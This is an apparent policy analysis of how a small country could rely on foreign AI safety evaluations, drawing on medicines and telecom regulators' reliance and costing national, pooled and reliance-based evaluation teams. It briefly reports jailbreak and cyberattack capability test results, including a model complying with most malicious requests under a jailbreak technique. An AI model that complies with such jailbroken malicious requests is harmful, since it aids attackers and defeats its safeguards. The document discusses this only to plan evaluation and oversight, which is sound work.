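South Africa's medicines regulator inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications when it opened in 2018. It cleared them by December 2022, using abridged reviews where companies could supply a foreign assessment and full reviews for most of the rest. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela et al., 2023) compared the two routes' median times in calendar days. The comparison excluded withdrawn applications, low-risk products and copies of medicines already registered in South Africa.

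| What the regulator reviewed | Abridged | Full | Applications compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of new drugs | 125 | 284 | 43 abridged, 29 full |
| Clinical evidence for new drugs | 230 | 329 | 50 abridged, 27 full |
| New drugs, from application to approval | 446 | 619 | not given |
| Quality of generics | 122 | 272 | 81 abridged, 72 full |

The abridged quality review of a new drug saved 159 days. Of these, 71 were saved because companies answered the regulator's questions in 34 days instead of 105. Danks and colleagues suspect that full reviews led to harder questions. Relying on a trusted authority's factory inspection probably saved even more time, since reviewing one took two or three hours and a physical inspection took about six months.

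The comparison may overstate the effect of reliance, because the regulator did not assign applications to the two routes at random. Only 20 to 30 per cent of applications included the unredacted reports that an abridged review required, and assessors noticed that multinational companies supplied complete sets more often. Those companies might also have got through a full review quickly. The sample of generics is also puzzling, because it had 73 abridged applications before exclusions and 81 afterwards. Several of the researchers, including Danks, work for the regulator.

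The regulator had serious difficulty obtaining the reports. Companies signed more than 130 letters allowing it to request foreign authorities' reports directly, but it received fewer than five reports this way. It then began signing agreements with the authorities.

### Were the faster approvals sound?

Danks and colleagues compared the South African labels of 50 new drugs with the reference authorities' labels. The contraindications, meaning the conditions in which a patient should not take the drug, differed for 37 drugs, and the advice on fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding differed for 42. South Africa's labels were generally stricter, and one listed 13 extra contraindications. The researchers did not follow the drugs after approval, so their study can't show whether abridged reviews let through more dangerous products.

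Danks and colleagues attribute this largely to assessors' caution and reluctance to rely on others, though they acknowledge that the South African population may differ in relevant ways. The differences are also good evidence that the assessors weren't copying. It is unknown whether the extra warnings protected patients or kept useful drugs from pregnant women.

There is better evidence for trusting one reference authority, WHO. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed laboratory tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Careful manufacturers may be more likely to seek prequalification, but the gap is very large. The survey supports relying on WHO's judgement of a manufacturer, though it provides little evidence about whether national regulators did their own part well in 90 days.

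### The cough syrups in The Gambia

In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died of acute kidney injury, and investigators linked the deaths to cough and cold syrups. That October, WHO warned that laboratories had found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, two poisonous industrial solvents, in four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals in the Indian state of Haryana. India's government said that samples kept at the factory were clean, but Gambian and American investigators concluded in 2023 that contaminated imported medicines had very probably caused the deaths.

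Haryana's regulator had licensed Maiden to make the syrups for export, and India's health ministry said the company had sold them only to The Gambia. The ministry added that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could do this. A Gambian inquiry also found that the importer had not registered the syrups, and the government dismissed the two most senior officials at its medicines agency.

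The Gambia was therefore depending on a foreign manufacturing licence and a company's paperwork, which did not count as reliance under WHO's definition. No reference authority appears to have assessed the syrups, so the country had no report to read and no approved product to compare them with.

There was no local registration or shipment testing. Registration would have let officials ask how Maiden tested its propylene glycol, the ingredient through which these poisons usually enter a syrup. Indian inspectors later found that Maiden had not tested the ingredient for these poisons. Testing each shipment in a laboratory would have been a more direct safeguard. Even a modest laboratory can screen syrups with thin-layer chromatography, a cheap method that separates chemicals on a coated plate.

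From July 2023, The Gambia required a laboratory in India to test medicines before they were shipped. In 2025, the country joined WHO's collaborative procedure, which should help it choose better manufacturers. But a good dossier can't reveal a bad batch, so shipments still need testing.

A company might build a chatbot on a well-known model and sell it only to Rwanda's clinics. The developer's home government may have tested the underlying model, but it has no reason to test the instructions, medical documents and filters that the company added. A Rwandan official who heard that "the model has been tested in Britain" could easily assume that the chatbot had been tested too.

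### An American phone in Nairobi

Telecom regulators rely on foreign tests of phones and other radio equipment because the measurements hold anywhere. A phone that transmits at a certain power and frequency in an American laboratory will do the same in Nairobi, but the rules about who may use that frequency differ between the United States and Kenya.

Many American cordless phones, sold as DECT 6.0, transmit between 1,920 and 1,930 megahertz. In Africa and Europe, mobile companies use those frequencies to carry 3G signals from handsets to masts. A cordless phone that passed every American test could therefore disrupt mobile service in Nairobi. Kenya's regulator can accept the measurements from those tests, but someone has to compare them with Kenya's frequency plan and confirm that the model on sale is the one the laboratory tested.

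The regulator also has to know who did the testing. For much radio equipment, the manufacturer can put the European CE mark on a product after declaring for itself that the product meets the standards. A regulator that accepts the mark without asking for the test report may be relying on the manufacturer's own assessment.

### Two published AI evaluations

Published AI evaluations vary in how much an outsider can check. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In September 2025, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

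| What an outsider would check | British evaluation of Mythos | American evaluation of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named, but few outsiders can get the model | Named, and anyone can download it |
| Safeguards | Not the subject; it measures skill at attacks | Tested on the downloaded models, not on DeepSeek's own app |
| Languages | No separate results | Mostly English; a test of political bias also used Chinese |
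| Methods | Describes the tasks and attempts, but the simulated network is not public | Uses many public benchmarks and some private ones |
| Omissions | States that no defenders were fighting back | Compares DeepSeek only with American models |

The main British test was a simulated attack on a company's network that took 32 steps. Mythos completed all of them in three of ten attempts. One success is enough to show a country that such an attack is possible. But the result is a poor guide to how many attacks will succeed, because with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent, and the test included no defenders.

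The Kenyan government cannot check the British institute's result itself, because it would need access to Mythos, which Anthropic restricts, and to the institute's simulated network. It has to trust the institute or ask for more detail.

The American evaluation is easier to check. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A Kenyan team could download that model and try 100 similar requests. If the American figure is right and the requests are comparable, the model should comply with between about 89 and 98 of them. The model has 671 billion parameters and fits on eight rented high-end chips. At the earlier price of $24 an hour for all eight, an afternoon's testing would cost about $100, plus the engineer's time for setup.

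A result of 70 would be a good reason to write to the American centre and ask for its exact prompts. It wouldn't prove the Americans wrong, because the Kenyan team might have used the jailbreak badly or made milder requests.

Neither evaluation would answer the childbirth question, because neither covers advice to nurses or gives results in Kiswahili. Safeguards and automated judges can perform differently in Kiswahili than in English.

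### How well the argument for reliance holds up

A small country has reason to accept a competent foreign institute's test results. A model's capabilities vary little between countries, so repeating the tests would teach the country little and take up the time of experts it needs for local questions.

Findings about a model's capabilities do apply in other countries, but only to the version that the institute tested. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within eight months of the British evaluation of Mythos Preview. Diagnostic tests have a similar problem, and *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* lists an unchanged regulatory version among WHO's conditions for using its collaborative procedure. Two of the regulators in the survey by Keyter and colleagues also refused to rely on an approval if the company had applied for it more than two years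 earlier.

How long a ministry relies on a foreign AI evaluation should depend on the finding. If an institute finds that a model can break into a network, the ministry can reasonably assume that later versions can too, but a finding that the model can't may not hold for the next release. Safeguards can get stronger or weaker from one version to the next, so the ministry needs new safeguard results for each.

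Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Medicines regulators have found that a public summary often isn't enough, and even South Africa struggled to get full reports. AI institutes have another reason to withhold details, because a precise account of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it. A poorer country may therefore get only a summary, without the failed runs or the findings the developer asked the institute to keep confidential.

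WHO's procedure suggests a way round this. When a ministry buys a model, the contract could require the developer to let the British or American institute share its full report with two named officials, on a secure site and under a confidentiality agreement. The institute would still have to agree. It could leave out the steps of an attack but disclose the version, the settings, the number of attempts and the tests it didn't finish.

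The reference authority also has interests of its own. The Trump administration, in its AI plan, told the American centre to evaluate Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that for a Kenyan official would also cover American AI.

Politics probably influenced which models the centre compared, though that doesn't make its results wrong, and outsiders can rerun some of the tests. A ministry with little money might have wanted DeepSeek compared with French or other Chinese models that it could also download. Britain's institute depends on American developers' cooperation, and it lost early access to some models in 2026 at the White House's request. A ministry would be safer using evaluations from two institutes whose governments want different things, provided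 that neither had simply repeated the other's results.

The claim that duplicating foreign evaluations wastes experts' time is mostly right. Suppose a team of four has 176 person-weeks a year. If a full evaluation takes 40 person-weeks, the team can do four a year. If reading a foreign evaluation and adding local tests takes eight, the team can cover 22 models or new versions.

But a team that never runs a full evaluation may lose the ability to judge one. Some of the regulators surveyed by Keyter and colleagues feared losing local expertise through reliance. South Africa's assessors, however, said that foreign reports taught new colleagues how to review a dossier and write good questions. The team of four could do one full evaluation a year, preferably repeating a foreign one, and still have time for 17 shorter reviews. That seems a reasonable use of its time to find out whether its reference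 authority makes mistakes.

The three types of medicines review can help a ministry decide where to spend its time:

| Type of review | Question about the model | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Can it find flaws in common software? | Confirms the version and uses the foreign result |
| Abridged | Will it help criminals commit fraud? | Reads the foreign result, then tests the safeguards in local languages |
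| Full | Does it give nurses safe advice? | Runs its own evaluation, alone or with neighbours |

### The least skill a relying state needs

WHO expects a regulator that relies on foreign findings to have senior staff who can apply them to local conditions. For AI, a government probably needs at least two permanent evaluators, an engineer and someone trained in statistics. They would also need some time from people who know the service, such as midwives or fraud investigators, and from a procurement lawyer.

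Between them, these people should be able to:

1. get the developer to confirm in writing which version the ministry will use, and compare it with the version in the foreign report
2. work out from the number of tasks and attempts how precise a result is
3. notice what the report leaves out, such as a language, a type of user or the filters in the finished product
4. write and mark 100 or more local questions and run them on the model
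5. repeat part of a foreign test when the model is available
6. tell a minister that a model which passed abroad isn't good enough, and have the legal means to stop the purchase

None of this requires white-box access or a large computer, but it does take practice.

A ministry without its own evaluators can still make some use of foreign evaluations. If Britain reports that a model often gives dangerous medical advice in English, the ministry has good reason to postpone a purchase, even if nobody there can judge the details. It shouldn't rely on a favourable report as readily, because the product may behave differently in its own clinics. Postponing can also do harm, since a good model might have saved lives in the meantime, so the ministry should use the delay to hire its first evaluator.

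## The three arrangements compared for one country

Suppose a lower-middle-income country of 30 million people has $500,000 a year to spend on evaluating AI, or $2.5 million over five years. The country and the sums below are illustrative. Claude Fable 5.2 is already on sale there. The health ministry wants to build the childbirth chatbot on it, and the central bank fears criminals will use it for mobile-money fraud. Nurses and fraudsters work in English and in two languages also spoken in neighbouring countries. The government wants to cover four models or new versions a year, which isn't many, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable in 2026 alone.

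Other governments spend far more. Dias gives initial allocations for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The 2025 figures are $36.5 million for the Canadian institute, $51 million for the EU's, $65 million for the British and $82 million for the American. These numbers are rough, and Startmag puts the American centre's funding at only about $10 million. Scaled to a population of 30 million, Brazil's allocation would be about $1 million and India's about $40,000, which might not pay for one engineer. A budget of $500,000 falls between the two. A much larger one is unlikely, because high public debt leaves many developing countries little to spend on AI, as Grigorian notes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026).

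### What people, models and chips cost

The $60,000 a year used here for an evaluator's pay is an assumption, because there seem to be no published figures for lower-middle-income governments. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* offers £65,000 to £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of basic salary, so an evaluator on £110,000 costs Britain about £128,000, or $170,000. A foreign adviser costs $315,000 a year at the IMF's standard rate.

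How long people stay matters as much as what they earn. In a steady state,

*S* = *h* × *t*

where *S* is the number of staff, *h* is the number of hires a year and *t* is the average stay in years. If evaluators stay for two and a half years, which is also an assumption, two hires a year keep a team of five. Over five years the ministry makes 15 hires, five at the start and ten replacements. Suppose each costs $20,000 to recruit and train, and spends six months learning. Five people supply 220 person-weeks a year, and the two newcomers lose 44 of them. The remaining 176 are enough for four full evaluations at 40 person-weeks each.

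Conversation tests are cheap to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. An answer that uses 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 8.8 cents, and using a similar model to mark it might add 4.4 cents. Asking 300 questions ten times each in three languages would therefore cost about $1,200.

Agent tests cost much more, because agents take many steps on each task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model cost an average of $10.85 a task on a general suite of professional work, or $4.47 at its lowest effort setting. At the higher price, running the Network's 156 agent tasks three times in each of three languages would cost about $15,200. This estimate may be too high, since fraud tasks are probably shorter. With an extra fifth for trial runs, the conversation and agent tests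 together would cost about $20,000 per model.

These prices could change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured only $3.76 a task for the same model at maximum effort on an older version of the suite. A less capable model can also be much cheaper to test. *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports $0.58 a task for one such model on that older suite.

The way evaluators set up an agent also affects the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on the same web tasks. One cost $1,577 and got 40 per cent right, while the other cost $171 and got 42 per cent right. Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. They can cut traditional question sets a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for ag ​tests this reduces the cost by a factor of about 3.5 at most. A ministry also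 needs to know how often a model fails, and a test that ranks models correctly may still be too small to measure that.

A country that relies on nobody must also test the model's general capabilities. The Decoder reports that one run of Artificial Analysis's earlier suite cost $9,940 for Fable 5, so the example allows $10,000 per model. It allows another $20,000 for 1,000 hours of work by clinicians, fraud investigators and translators, at an assumed $20 an hour. These bring the cost of a full evaluation to $50,000 before staff pay.

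Chip rental makes up less than 3 per cent of the national team's costs in this example, so even free chips would save little. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $4.61 an hour for the H200 in November 2026, with listings from $2.09 to $13.78. Eight H200s have enough memory to run a large open-weight model, and renting them at the median price for 400 hours a year costs about $14,800. India makes chips available for 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar, according to ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026).

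### Four ways to spend the money

**A national team alone.** Five evaluators do everything, including the general capability tests.

**Seconded experts.** Two foreign advisers stay for three years and work with three local evaluators. The advisers spend half their time teaching, so the group manages three full evaluations a year. After they leave, the local staff manage two a year, for a total of 13 evaluations in five years.

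**A pool of six states.** A shared centre runs every test in six regional languages, and each state's yearly cost is

*C* = *F*/*m* + *L* + *K*

Each member's annual cost is *F*/*m* + *L* + *K*, where *F* is the centre's fixed cost, *m* the number of members, *L* the cost of local staff and specialists, and *K* the cost of coordination. Suppose the centre has six members and employs eight evaluators at $80,000 each. With $96,000 for hiring, $200,000 for model use, $15,000 for chips and $150,000 for an office and secretariat, *F* is $1.101 million, or $183,500 per member. Each state also keeps two evaluators and pays its own clinicians and markers, so *L* is $224,000. Meetings and travel bring *K* to $40,000. The total for each state is $447,500 a year.

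Under **reliance with a reading team**, two evaluators read foreign reports and add a small local test of 100 questions and 50 agent tasks to each. The local test costs $6,500 per model, including 200 hours of specialists' time. Once a year, the evaluators also repeat part of a foreign evaluation, for $10,000, and they rent chips for 200 hours.

The table gives each option's cost over five years in thousands of dollars.

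| | National team | Seconded experts | Pool of six | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local evaluators' pay | 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Foreign advisers | – | 1,890 | – | – |
| Hiring and training | 300 | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| Model use and specialists | 1,000 | 650 | 400 | 180 |
| Rented chips | 74 | 74 | in the centre's cost | 37 |
| Share of the centre | – | – | 918 | – |
| Meetings and travel | – | – | 200 | – |
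| **Total** | **2,874** | **3,694** | **2,238** | **937** |

The totals leave out lawyers and existing ministry offices, which every option needs. They also count staff as in post from the first day. This overstates the pool's value for money, since members might pay for years of negotiation before the centre tests anything.

Most of the national team's cost is for people. Pay and hiring account for 63 per cent of the total, and the specialists' time for another 14 per cent.

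The times to a first result below are guesses. They assume that hiring takes six months and that new local staff need another six before they can run a full evaluation unsupervised. A regional centre also needs an agreement between governments.

| | National team | Seconded experts | Pool of six | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cost | $2.87 million | $3.69 million, of which a donor might pay $1.89 million | $2.24 million | $0.94 million |
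| First result | About 14 months | About 8 months | About 2 years, or much longer with a treaty | About 7 months |
| Local risks covered | Health advice and fraud in all three languages, for four models a year | The same, for three models a year and later two | Regional languages and common frauds; less on national services | Small checks of health advice and fraud |
| Who can stop the work | The home government, or the developer by withdrawing the model | The same, plus the donor and the advisers' employer | The same as for a national team, plus the host state and other members | The same as for a national team, plus the foreign institute and its government |
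| What remains if a donor or partner leaves | The whole team | Three local evaluators, if they have stayed | Two evaluators, and the tests if the agreement gives members copies | Two evaluators with nothing new to read |

If the government pays for everything, only the pool and reliance fit within its $2.5 million. If a donor pays the advisers, secondment costs the government $1.8 million, less than the pool would. The donor would pay about another $145,000 for each of the 13 evaluations.

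The national team covers local risks best, but a paid account limits what it can learn. Anthropic's safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so a cyberattack test on Fable 5.2 could partly measure one of those models. Security teams can apply for wider access, but Anthropic may refuse. Anthropic also keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default, so the health ministry would have to remove patients' names from real clinic questions before using them in a test.

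### When the ranking changes

If the average stay were halved to 15 months, total costs would barely change, but the money would pay for less evaluation work. The national team would need four hires a year instead of two, would lose 88 person-weeks to training, and could complete three evaluations a year. If the civil service allowed only two hires a year, the team would shrink to two or three people and complete one evaluation a year. In that case, the ministry would learn more from reading foreign reports, though it would know less about its own services.

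The reading team is the cheapest option, but it is also the most likely to leave the ministry with nobody who remembers how the last test worked. If evaluators leave independently and at a constant rate, the chance that both of its members leave within a year is about 11 per cent, or 30 per cent with the shorter stay. For the team of five, the chance that everyone leaves is less than 1 per cent, or about 5 per cent with the shorter stay.

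For the pool, the number of members matters most:

| Members | Yearly cost to each state | Cheaper than a national team ($575,000)? | Within the $500,000 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $631,000 | No | No |
| 4 | $539,000 | Yes | No |
| 5 | $484,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | $448,000 | Yes | Yes |

A pool of six can lose one member, but not two, and stay within this country's budget. The founding agreement could require a year's notice and a year's fees from any state that leaves. That would give the others time to find a replacement or cut the centre's staff.

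More thorough testing makes pooling more attractive. Hugging Face estimates that one pass of nine models through nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000, and that eight passes would cost about $320,000. If the example country ran its agent tasks eight times instead of three, the national team's five-year cost would rise by about $610,000. A pool member's would rise by about $200,000, even though the centre tests twice as many languages.

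Losing access to the model hurts every option. After an order like the one of June 2026, the national team would still cost $75,000 a quarter in pay while it waited. It could test an open-weight model in the meantime, at least for cyber risks, though that would not show how Fable answers nurses. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

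Relying on foreign reports works only while other institutes test most of the models that the country uses. The reading team has about 70 useful person-weeks a year. If foreign institutes publish usable reports on three of the four models, the team can review those in 24 person-weeks and fully evaluate the fourth in 40, provided that it gives up its yearly repeat of a foreign test. With reports on only two models, it would need 96 person-weeks. Foreign institutes may well test Fable, but they are less likely to test a small company's model.

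If the country had to offer its evaluators salaries of $120,000 to keep them from leaving for foreign employers, only reliance would stay within budget, at about $1.5 million. Even a donor-funded secondment would cost the government $2.7 million.

### A mixed arrangement

The government can use different arrangements for different risks. It can rely on foreign institutes to test general capabilities, share language tests with its neighbours, and keep a small team for decisions about its own services.

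General capabilities are the best area in which to rely on other institutes' evaluations, because they vary least between countries and cost the most to test well. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. Running a model with any given capability soon gets cheaper, so criminals may be able to afford capabilities next year that only a rich institute can test today. A country with $500,000 a year can't keep up with this testing, but it can use the results to secure its computers.

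The shared language team can be much smaller than the full regional centre. Three evaluators would cost $240,000 a year. Hiring would add $36,000, model use in six languages $160,000, and chips $15,000. If a member's university lends the office, the total is $451,000, or about $75,000 for each of six states. Speakers from the member states would mark the answers.

At home, the government would employ three evaluators: an engineer, a statistician, and someone who knows the health service well. Together they would have about 106 useful person-weeks a year. Reviewing four foreign reports and adding local tests would take 32 of those weeks, and a full evaluation of the childbirth chatbot would take 40. The other 34 could go to language tests, advice to ministers, and checks on foreign results.

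| Part of the mixed arrangement | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for three national evaluators | $900,000 |
| Their hiring and training | $180,000 |
| Small local tests of four models a year | $130,000 |
| One full evaluation a year, without general capability tests | $200,000 |
| Share of the language team | $376,000 |
| Marking regional language tests | $120,000 |
| Meetings and travel | $100,000 |
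| Rented chips | $37,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,043,000** |

This is about $409,000 a year, which leaves $91,000. In the first year, $79,000 of that would pay for a foreign adviser for three months, long enough to run one evaluation with the new staff. In later years, the money could go towards better pay. The arrangement would stay within budget as long as the national evaluators cost no more than about $90,000 each.

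The mix costs more than twice as much as reliance. For the extra $1.1 million, the government gets its own full evaluation every year, proper tests in the two regional languages and a third evaluator. The chance that the whole national team leaves within a year falls from 11 per cent to about 4 per cent.

On cost alone, the language team is the hardest part to justify. If the country left the team and tested its two regional languages itself, it would save $95,000 a year in fees and travel but spend about $53,000 on model use and $72,000 on a fourth evaluator. Sharing therefore saves only about $30,000 a year with six members, and with four it costs slightly more than working alone. The stronger reason to share is that neighbours can supply markers and continue the work when one country's engineer resigns.

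Reusing other people's work could reduce these costs. Across 13 assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that each one made the next cheaper because the templates and questions already existed. Hugging Face wants evaluators to publish every answer and setting in a common format instead of a single score. If Britain's institute did this for tests that are safe to publish, the national team could regrade the answers by its own rules without paying to run the model again.

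The government should set up the three parts in order of how quickly each can start. It can hire its evaluators and start reading foreign reports within the first year, then run its own evaluation of the chatbot early in the second. The language team can follow once enough neighbours have agreed. The first evaluation of the chatbot has to cover all three languages, because nurses' advice in the two regional languages shouldn't wait for that agreement.
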